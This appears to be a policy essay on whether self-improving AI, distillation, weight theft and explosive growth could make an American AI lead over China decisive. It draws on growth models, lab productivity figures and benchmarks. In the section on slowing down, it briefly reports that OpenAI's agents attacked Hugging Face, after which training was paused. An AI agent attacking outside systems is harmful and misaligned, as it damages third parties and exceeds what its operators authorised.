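Four cases are too few to estimate the odds for AI, and people have chosen these four for too many different reasons. They do suggest that the side that is behind needs both time and the means to respond. The Aztecs had almost no time, and Iraq could not have built comparable weapons in the months it had. The Soviet Union had scientists, industry and four years. China has the scientists and the industry, so the historical case for a decisive American lead depends on China running out of time. How much time China would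 have depends on how far AI can speed up AI research, which can't be measured from earlier technologies.

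## Would self-improving AI turn a lead of months into one nobody can close?

American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months. If AI did most of the research that improves AI, that lead might matter much more than it would in most industries. A laboratory that makes its models twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips and use the extra ones to work on the next improvement.

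AI systems do research on AI, and their discoveries improve the software (the algorithms, training methods and data). The improved software gives the laboratory more or better AI systems to do research, and the loop repeats. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But if each discovery is harder to make than the last, the loop can also slow to a stop.

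### The condition for acceleration

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way of modelling the loop, which borrows from the economist Charles Jones's work on economic growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the amount of compute. If AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers is proportional to *C* × *A*. The model then gives:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

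Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help. Twice as many people (or AI systems) working at the same time usually make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the workforce doubles too. That multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of research effort eventually yields λ/β doublings of software efficiency, which is more than one when λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of effort yields 1.6 doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, each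 doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the one before.

Those values are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. The outcome is uncertain because it depends on a small difference between two rough estimates. If λ is 0.8, moving β from 0.7 to 0.9 turns acceleration into slowdown. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because returns may later get worse or better.

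### What six months would be worth

Suppose the follower goes through the same stages as the leader at the same pace, but six months later. If capability always doubles every six months, the leader stays exactly twice as capable as the follower. If instead the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the last, the leader is twice as capable at month 6, about 4.4 times as capable after five doublings (just past month 20), and about 26 times as capable after ten (just before month 27).

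The follower is still only six months behind, but six months now contain nearly five doublings instead of one. But if each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, six months contain less and less progress, and the leader is only about 1.7 times ahead after three doublings.

The 80% pattern cannot go on forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 30 months and make capability infinite. Ord traces such results to the assumption, made in most earlier models, that improvement is continuous. In practice, a laboratory has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gain from each cycle.

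Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations of AI could shrink arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines replace human researchers, then continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

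For the follower, this is a very different prospect from an endless explosion. If doublings in the example never take less than one month, the lead stops growing at about 64 times, around month 32, because six months then always contain six doublings. If they never take less than three months, it stops at 4 times. And once the leader levels off, the follower reaches the same height six months later and the lead is gone. (A minimum generation time doesn't always cap the lead. If every trip round the loop brought a larger proportional gain than the last, the follower would keep falling further behind in relative terms.)

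It is also unclear what "26 times ahead" would mean outside the model. If *A* is efficiency, the leader has 26 times as many AI researchers per chip, but they needn't be cleverer than the follower's. Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. If *A* is ability, the size of the lead depends on how ability is measured. The progress of chess programs looks steady in Elo, the usual rating system, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A government could not tell from a large ratio on some index whether it could defeat its rival.

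### Kokotajlo's argument from steady growth

A decisive lead might not require an intelligence explosion. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could gain such a lead even if AI develops like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects, but 10 to 100 times faster. Others who expected continuous growth thought that rival projects would always be only slightly behind the leader, and that coalitions would form to balance it. Kokotajlo reasons that if a 30-year lead in ordinary technology is enough for one state to overpower the rest, a 3-year lead would be enough at ten times the speed, and a lead of about four months at a hundred times. The leader could protect its position by keeping its discoveries secret.

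At ten times the normal speed, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress. A fiftyfold speed-up would make the same lead worth 30 years. That speed-up matches the one in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison and is about the middle of Kokotajlo's range.

The argument also requires secrets to leak no faster than they do today. If they leaked ten times faster, it would fail, because the follower would pick up discoveries as quickly as the leader made them. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version. The arithmetic still holds, but only at speeds no economy has ever reached.

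### How much of the loop had closed by late 2026

Leaders at top AI laboratories say AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He said this was starting to happen across the industry. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expected the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. Both men have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, but they made these claims while arguing that AI companies should slow down, which makes a sales motive less likely.

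Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that a typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as they would without it. The AI testing group METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, so the true figure is probably lower.

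OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures effort instead. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. An hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of human work, though. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months, a person had to step in at least once. OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

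These figures are weak evidence of whether AI itself was improving faster. That is also hard to tell from Anthropic's capability scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of those scores, finds that growth nearly doubled, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4, if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. The difference comes mostly from one strong model, Mythos Preview. An unusually large model could cause such a jump without self-improvement.

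### Can AI choose the experiments?

AI systems are now excellent at pursuing a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But the slowest human step limits how much these gains speed up research as a whole, an instance of Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The bigger obstacle is what researchers call taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean.

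*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure part of this in October. One AI system acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next, but it may not write or run experiment code. A second system, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming, so the first gets no credit for programming skill. The test has eight unpublished tasks. In a published example that is not part of the test, the task is to choose the best training text from a messy pool of web pages in nine languages.

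Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same programmer and had the same budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

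Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before then it took 14 months to double.

For the competition with China, the change in pace matters more than the score. If Chinese models followed the same path seven months behind, they would have trailed by a factor of about 1.4 at the old pace and about 5 at the new one. In this small area of AI research, as in the worked example, the same delay produces a larger disadvantage when progress speeds up.

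But Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the final results. The models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but only gradually better at improving on it. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. By that measure, a model seven months behind would still trail by a factor of only about 1.4.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens the finding as evidence against the models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent something.

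Real research is also messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. They also chose the problem in every task, so the models didn't have to. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

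Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a model, built by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI progress would sustain itself. For that to happen in the model, AI's contribution to research effort must grow by about 17% for each point that AI gains on Epoch AI's capability index. Cunningham's group estimated the actual figure at about 9%, but they left out taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn add it, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham's group considers plausible.

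This holds only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. OpenAI did not meet that condition in September 2026, because people there still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculation a naive extrapolation. I find it useful mainly because it shows how close the estimates are to the threshold and how much depends on removing the last people from the process.

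### Scarce chips

Even brilliant AI researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. Eth and Davidson point out that training a new system from scratch takes months and that testing new algorithms often takes a lot of compute. They think there may be ways around both delays. For instance, with better algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Better judgment about which experiments to run also helps, since a researcher who needs half as many has in effect doubled the speed of the chips.

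Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that laboratories make on the way to using larger computers, and says that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. That is a reason to doubt that better algorithms can replace hardware. OpenAI's figures don't separate algorithmic progress from compute, because its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but its supply of compute had also grown significantly.

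If chips limit progress, an intelligence explosion is less likely, but the American position may be stronger. With λ at 0.5 in Ord's equation, the 11-fold American compute advantage that Anthropic cites for tighter export controls would let the leader move about 3.3 times as fast as a follower with equally good software. A stage that took the leader six months would take the follower about twenty.

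The delay would then grow, which never happens in the example with two equal countries. The leader could pull away even if λ were smaller than β and progress were slowing in both countries. Anyone who argues that scarce compute would prevent a runaway lead therefore needs to explain why the scarcity wouldn't hurt the country with fewer chips more.

### Harder ideas and Thorstad's critique

Rendall and colleagues count *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that the idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up everything else, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance. He thinks such an extraordinary prediction needs much better evidence than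 its proponents have given.

Ideas do get harder to find in most sciences, but progress can still accelerate if the research workforce grows quickly enough to compensate. A country that relies on people has to wait for them to grow up and finish their degrees, while in the self-improvement loop the workforce grows with every improvement in the software. Whether that is enough depends again on whether λ or β is larger, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown which is.

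His comparison between computing power and performance has the same problem that Ord raises about chess, where the same progress looks modest on one scale and enormous on another. But Ord's answer does little to support the case for an intelligence explosion, because people who expect one have no agreed scale either.

Thorstad's critique is most persuasive against the idea that machines could improve themselves to almost unlimited intelligence. A country could gain an important lead from much less. Ord also thinks the most extreme growth is harder to achieve than earlier models implied, but he points out that self-improvement could be dangerous if it only made AI research ten times faster. Each year would then bring a decade of ordinary progress, even if research never sped up further.

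### Slowing down on purpose

The leading laboratories could also decide not to run the self-improvement loop at full speed. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until laboratories share safety standards.

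OpenAI has already tried a limited pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. In August it also restricted work on its new Astra model, and the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute naturally shifts to other uses when new controls are introduced. Limiting work on one kind of model may therefore slow a laboratory less than it appears to.

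A slowdown that did work would use up the American lead. If only the American companies stopped, China would catch up in seven months on average. Amodei, writing in September, hoped that slowing down might give safety research "even an extra year or two", which is longer than the present lead. He wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls, so his plan works only if China agrees to slow down or lacks the chips to catch up.

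An agreement to slow down or pause would be hard to verify. Anthropic says it expects it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead. Believing that self-improvement could make a small lead decisive gives developers a reason to cheat. If both governments believed this, they would find it hardest to stop at the most dangerous stage of AI development.

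### When the follower enters the same loop

Chinese laboratories can take the same route to self-improving AI by using their own models for research, and a laboratory seven months behind should be able to start about seven months later. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, but left them out of their trend because none was at the frontier when it came out. A model can still help build its successor without being at the frontier.

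With equal resources, then, self-improvement does not prevent the follower from reaching any particular level. But while growth is accelerating, the same delay in time leaves the follower further behind in capability. That gap could be decisive if the leader acted before the follower reached the same stage.

The case for a lead that nobody can close is stronger when the leader has more resources, because the follower then takes longer at every stage. Yet the United States has had far more compute than China for years, and Chinese models have stayed only months behind. Either extra chips produce less progress than this argument implies, or Chinese laboratories have made some of their progress by copying American ones, stealing from them or reading what they publish. If Chinese laboratories do rely on American work, faster self-improvement in American AI would also give them more to copy.

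## Could the follower copy, steal or rediscover its way level?

Chinese laboratories can narrow an American lead by training their models on the answers of American models, stealing the models outright, hiring people who know how to build them, reading published research, or making the same discoveries themselves. All of these take time, so they can stop the lead from becoming decisive only if China catches up before the United States is far enough ahead to act on its advantage.

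### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI's average delay of seven months covers models released up to December 2025. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared publicly released models from both countries and put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a shorter delay, but it compared open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training) and run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their delay is a rough guide to China's.

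In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

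A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of K3's hacking skills, which matter more for overpowering a rival. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to use one to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. So a model can match the frontier in one skill and be far behind in another.

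These figures also depend on the method. Companies release models only every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, which overstates or understates the delay, or can fit smooth lines through both countries' scores. The choice can matter a lot. Edwards and Emberson's four months correspond to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

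A more serious weakness is that public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimates that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skills, and Anthropic had been working with the model for some time before then. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the public gap at under two months. Another replied that the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released its latest model within weeks of finishing it. The six-month figure is a guess, but if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, public comparisons understate the gap.

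### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's answers, can be quick. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They chose about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. They published their paper in November, about two months after OpenAI released the first version of o1.

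Chinese companies now do this on a much larger scale. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six of them of running organised campaigns against American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.AI took billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers to hide the source of their requests, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

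A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to Reuters. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. This defence has some merit because American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products.

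Sources disagree about how much of China's progress the practice explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and gave as much weight to engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, also thought it unlikely to be the main factor (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She relied on public information available in April, and the agencies may have seen more. However, a count of exchanges measures only how hard a company tried to copy a model, not how much its own model improved.

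Distillation also limits the follower, however hard it tries, to copying abilities that the leader's model displays to customers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking. This is plausible because safeguards on American companies' public models block much of this work, leaving little to copy. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

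At today's pace, distillation is fast enough to help a follower stay within months of the leader, but it works only while the leader sells access. Chinese companies could not openly buy access to Mythos Preview, and if a laboratory kept its best model entirely to itself, they could not distil it.

### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to erase a lead of months. The thief would get the whole model, including any abilities the developer hides from customers. Toner writes that a leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which makes them awkward but not impossible to smuggle out. Five terabytes would take about 11 hours to transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

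Thieves have already taken other secrets from the AI industry. Toner lists a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of taking files mostly about the company's AI chips, and a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. None of these cases involved a frontier model's weights, but a theft of weights might stay secret. RAND found in 2024 that the laboratories had many security gaps they could close immediately.

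Stealing a model would bring the follower level with the leader on the day of the theft, but the leader would keep improving its models. With today's models, the follower would fall behind again unless it kept stealing. A model that could do AI research by itself would be much more valuable to steal, because the follower could use it to develop the next model.

### Open weights, staff and published papers

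When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model the same day. American companies keep their strongest models closed, so open release does little to bring China level with them. It does help Chinese laboratories learn from one another. It also helps Americans, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Open release makes it harder for either country to leave the rest of the world far behind, but this may not last. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves.

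The methods for training a model are easier to take than its weights. Toner notes that a training secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often take these secrets with them when they change jobs. Published papers spread methods even more widely. Google researchers, for example, described distillation in a 2015 paper. Laboratories can stop publishing, but their methods would still spread through researchers who leave.

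If AI systems made most of the discoveries, a departing engineer would know a smaller share of them and might not understand the important ones. But the systems would probably keep written records of their experiments, which a hacker could take in bulk.

### Independent discovery

Twice in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same major result at almost the same time. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic published its own within days. According to its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s.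 The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described these two releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

These cases suggest that neither company was far ahead in this kind of mathematics. They are weaker evidence of independent discovery than they look, because a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish it as soon as a competitor does. Ideas also pass between the companies. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said the company had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with an Anthropic researcher. OpenAI denied having seen that work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

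Both companies are also American, so they can buy the same chips without facing export controls and hire from the same pool of researchers. They keep pace with each other, which is a good reason to doubt that one American company could gain a long lead over the others, but much weaker evidence about China.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a better test. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 137 of OpenAI's o1-mini from September but below the 143 of the full o1, which came out in December. DeepSeek had therefore matched one of the first reasoning models in just over four months. It is unclear how much of this was independent, because the American agencies date DeepSeek's distillation campaigns to late 2024, but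 knowing that the method worked helped DeepSeek either way.

### A copied model still needs chips

Even a perfect copy of a model needs chips to run on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just loading them would fill the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and serving millions of users takes far more chips. With output in 2026 equal to only 4% of Nvidia's, Huawei can do little to ease the shortage. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Egypt Independent that Chinese AI developers who turn to domestic chipmakers "can't get the volume".

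Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have 11 times as much compute as China under tighter controls. China could then run about one copy of a stolen model for every 11 American ones. That would be plenty for some purposes, since a small team of AI agents might be enough to find a flaw in a power grid's software or design a weapon. But doing AI research or running much of an economy would take enormous numbers of copies, so the shortage of compute would limit China there. Compute also matters for copying, since Anthropic points out that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of it to distil a model effectively.

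Chinese companies can use more American chips than export controls allow them to buy, which reduces their shortage. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law does not prevent this, because it controls chip sales but not remote use.

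### Could controls stretch the lead to two years?

Anthropic thinks that if Washington closed these loopholes and stopped distillation, it "may be possible" to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, roughly two to three times the average lead since 2023. It argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent to keep up but not the compute, and have stayed close only by getting American chips and American models' answers.

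Some Chinese executives seem to agree that a lack of chips is holding China back. In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and cited American export controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's account also fits the gap of up to nine months that Ahmed reported in November, after a crackdown on distillation.

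Yet Kimi K3 came out only two months after Anthropic made its argument. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index, which Sentinel treats as the level of Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so the Chinese model would be at most nine months behind. A 12-month lead looks attainable, since Epoch AI has measured gaps as large as 14 months. A 24-month lead would be far longer than any it has recorded since 2023, and if Toner is right that distillation is not the main factor, ending distillation would not be enough to produce one.

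### Copying a leader that is speeding up

At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month delay leaves a follower about 5 points behind. If AI research ran ten times faster, the same delay would leave it about 47 points behind, which is more than the gap between the original GPT-4 of 2023 and GPT-6 Astra.

To keep up, the follower would have to copy faster too. Stealing weights already takes only hours, and a thief can send a training secret in a message. Distillation is harder to speed up, because the follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect its answers and train on them. Independent discovery could speed up if Chinese laboratories automated their own research, but with fewer chips, their automated research would probably be slower than the leader's.

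The leader would also have more reason to keep its models to itself. American laboratories now need to sell their best models to help pay for the next ones. But if a few months of secret progress were worth more than a few months of sales, a laboratory with enough money might stop releasing its best models, and China would be unable to distill them when it most needed to. If the Chinese government foresaw this, it would have a strong incentive to steal the weights early, or to sabotage the American projects if it couldn't.

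## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A leader might not need to keep its models secret or threaten anyone if its economy grew fast enough. A country that outgrew all the others for long enough would eventually produce nearly all of the world's output. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson describes this as a route to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage that involves no aggression and breaks no international norms. He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

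### Growth without workers

A country's limited supply of workers normally reduces what it gains from further investment. A company can build a second factory, but it needs more workers to run it, so each extra machine in the country adds less output than the one before. If AI and robots could replace workers, the company could buy its labour along with its machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) calls such AI and robots "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which its owners can accumulate like capital.

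In the simplest model of such an economy, output depends only on capital, which includes chips and robots:

growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output the country invests, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. If capital is worth three years of output, *A* is one third. With *s* at 25% and *d* at 5%, the economy grows by about 3% a year, and a shortage of workers never slows it down. It grows faster if the machines get better or cheaper.

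Workers' savings pay for part of the investment in machines, and rapid automation could cut wages before it had created enough other income to replace those savings. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point where savings from capital and artificial labour are enough to pay for further automation. After that, the owners of the machines could keep adding more even if workers had nothing left to invest.

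Growth could also speed up as the economy got bigger. In Davidson's simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and initially grows at 30% a year. Everyone else together produces 40%, and so initially grows at 20%. The leader's share reaches 69% after two years and 86% after three. A few months later the equation makes the leader's output infinite, so it can describe growth only for a limited period. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gets a similar explosion from a different model, in which companies accumulate both capital and the data that lets them automate more tasks. Accumulating capital or data alone produces only finite growth.

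### Davidson's conditions

If larger economies grow faster, a country with less than half of world output would struggle to outgrow the rest, because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as a single, larger economy. Davidson puts the American share at about 25%, so the United States would first have to double it. He finds this plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73%. But Britain started with a very small share and never came close to producing half the world's output.

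A group of countries could outgrow the rest of the world more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. RAND has modelled a contest between two such blocs. The members of a bloc would have to trust each other, though, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid a split.

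The leader would also have to accept being poorer for a while. No country makes everything that advanced chips require. Without trade, for example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. A leader that could survive such a break might also threaten one to get better terms of trade.

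Davidson is least sure that the leader could stop its technology from spreading. The US government would have to keep American companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, which would lower American income. Even if the models stayed secret, a foreign buyer could reverse-engineer a robot. He expects only a large, coordinated effort to work. He thinks an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is the most likely to attempt one, and it could build on today's chip controls. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

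A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson was too worried about leaks. The reader argued that during an intelligence explosion, a company made up of AI systems would have no human spies. Even a small country might then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument addresses espionage well, but not leaks through the products that the leader sells.

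### What 30% growth would take

The leader could also pull ahead without accelerating growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Suppose a country with 26% of world output grows at 30% while the rest of the world grows at 3%. Its output relative to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 26%, each year. It passes half of world output in about 4.5 years and 90% in about 14. If the rest of the world also speeds up, this takes much longer:

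| Growth in the rest of the world | Years until the leader has half | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5 | 14 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 19 |
| 20% | 13 | 41 |

To outgrow the rest of the world combined, a country would have to keep growing faster for years. If everyone else reached 30% growth seven months after the leader, the leader's share of world output would rise from 26% to about 29% and then stop. To pass half, it would need a head start of four and a half years, nearly eight times the average American lead in AI models. If growth accelerated, a shorter head start would be enough, because the leader would gain more share in each month of its lead.

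Under the formula for growth without workers, 30% annual growth would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year if the country still invested 25% of its output. That is about four times as much as in the earlier example. If the country invested half of its output, 70 cents would be enough. This is more plausible than it may sound if machines can do everything. Davidson estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double after AGI, and later came to think that faster growth was more plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% a year once machines can do all human tasks. Most of the disagreement is about how soon, if ever, machines will do all of them.

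### Tasks that stay slow

Cheap computing has not produced explosive growth so far. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that period, the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

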